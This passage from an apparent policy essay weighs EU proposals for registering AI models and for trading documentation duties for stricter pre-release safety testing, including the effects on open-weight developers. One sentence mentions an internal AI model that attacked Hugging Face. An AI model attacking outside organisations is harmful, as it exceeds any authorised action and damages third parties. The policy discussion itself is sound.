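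Registration could also leave Europeans with fewer models. If a foreign developer ignored the register, careful firms would have to stop using its weights, while hobbyists and attackers would keep using them. And because developers would only have to register models when they deploy them publicly, the register would not contain internal models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Lawmakers could instead require registration when training passes a threshold, but the AI Office would then need a way to find companies that don't register.

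Letting developers write fewer documents in return for more thorough tests before release would do little to stop them closing their models, because paperwork is a small part of compliance costs. Strict testing could even increase the pressure to close models, since open weights need more tests. Public funding for those tests would offset this pressure.

If a developer stays out of Europe because it cannot tell which documents the Commission will accept, the proposal would still help, since a short list of required tests with clear pass marks is easier to plan for than a file that an official judges later. Authorities would lose some information about how developers train their models, which matters for copyright and for tracing the cause of a fault. They could keep the most important information by requiring every developer, including exempt ones, to submit safety test results. Developers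 releasing open weights would have to submit these results before the upload, while they can still decide not to publish.
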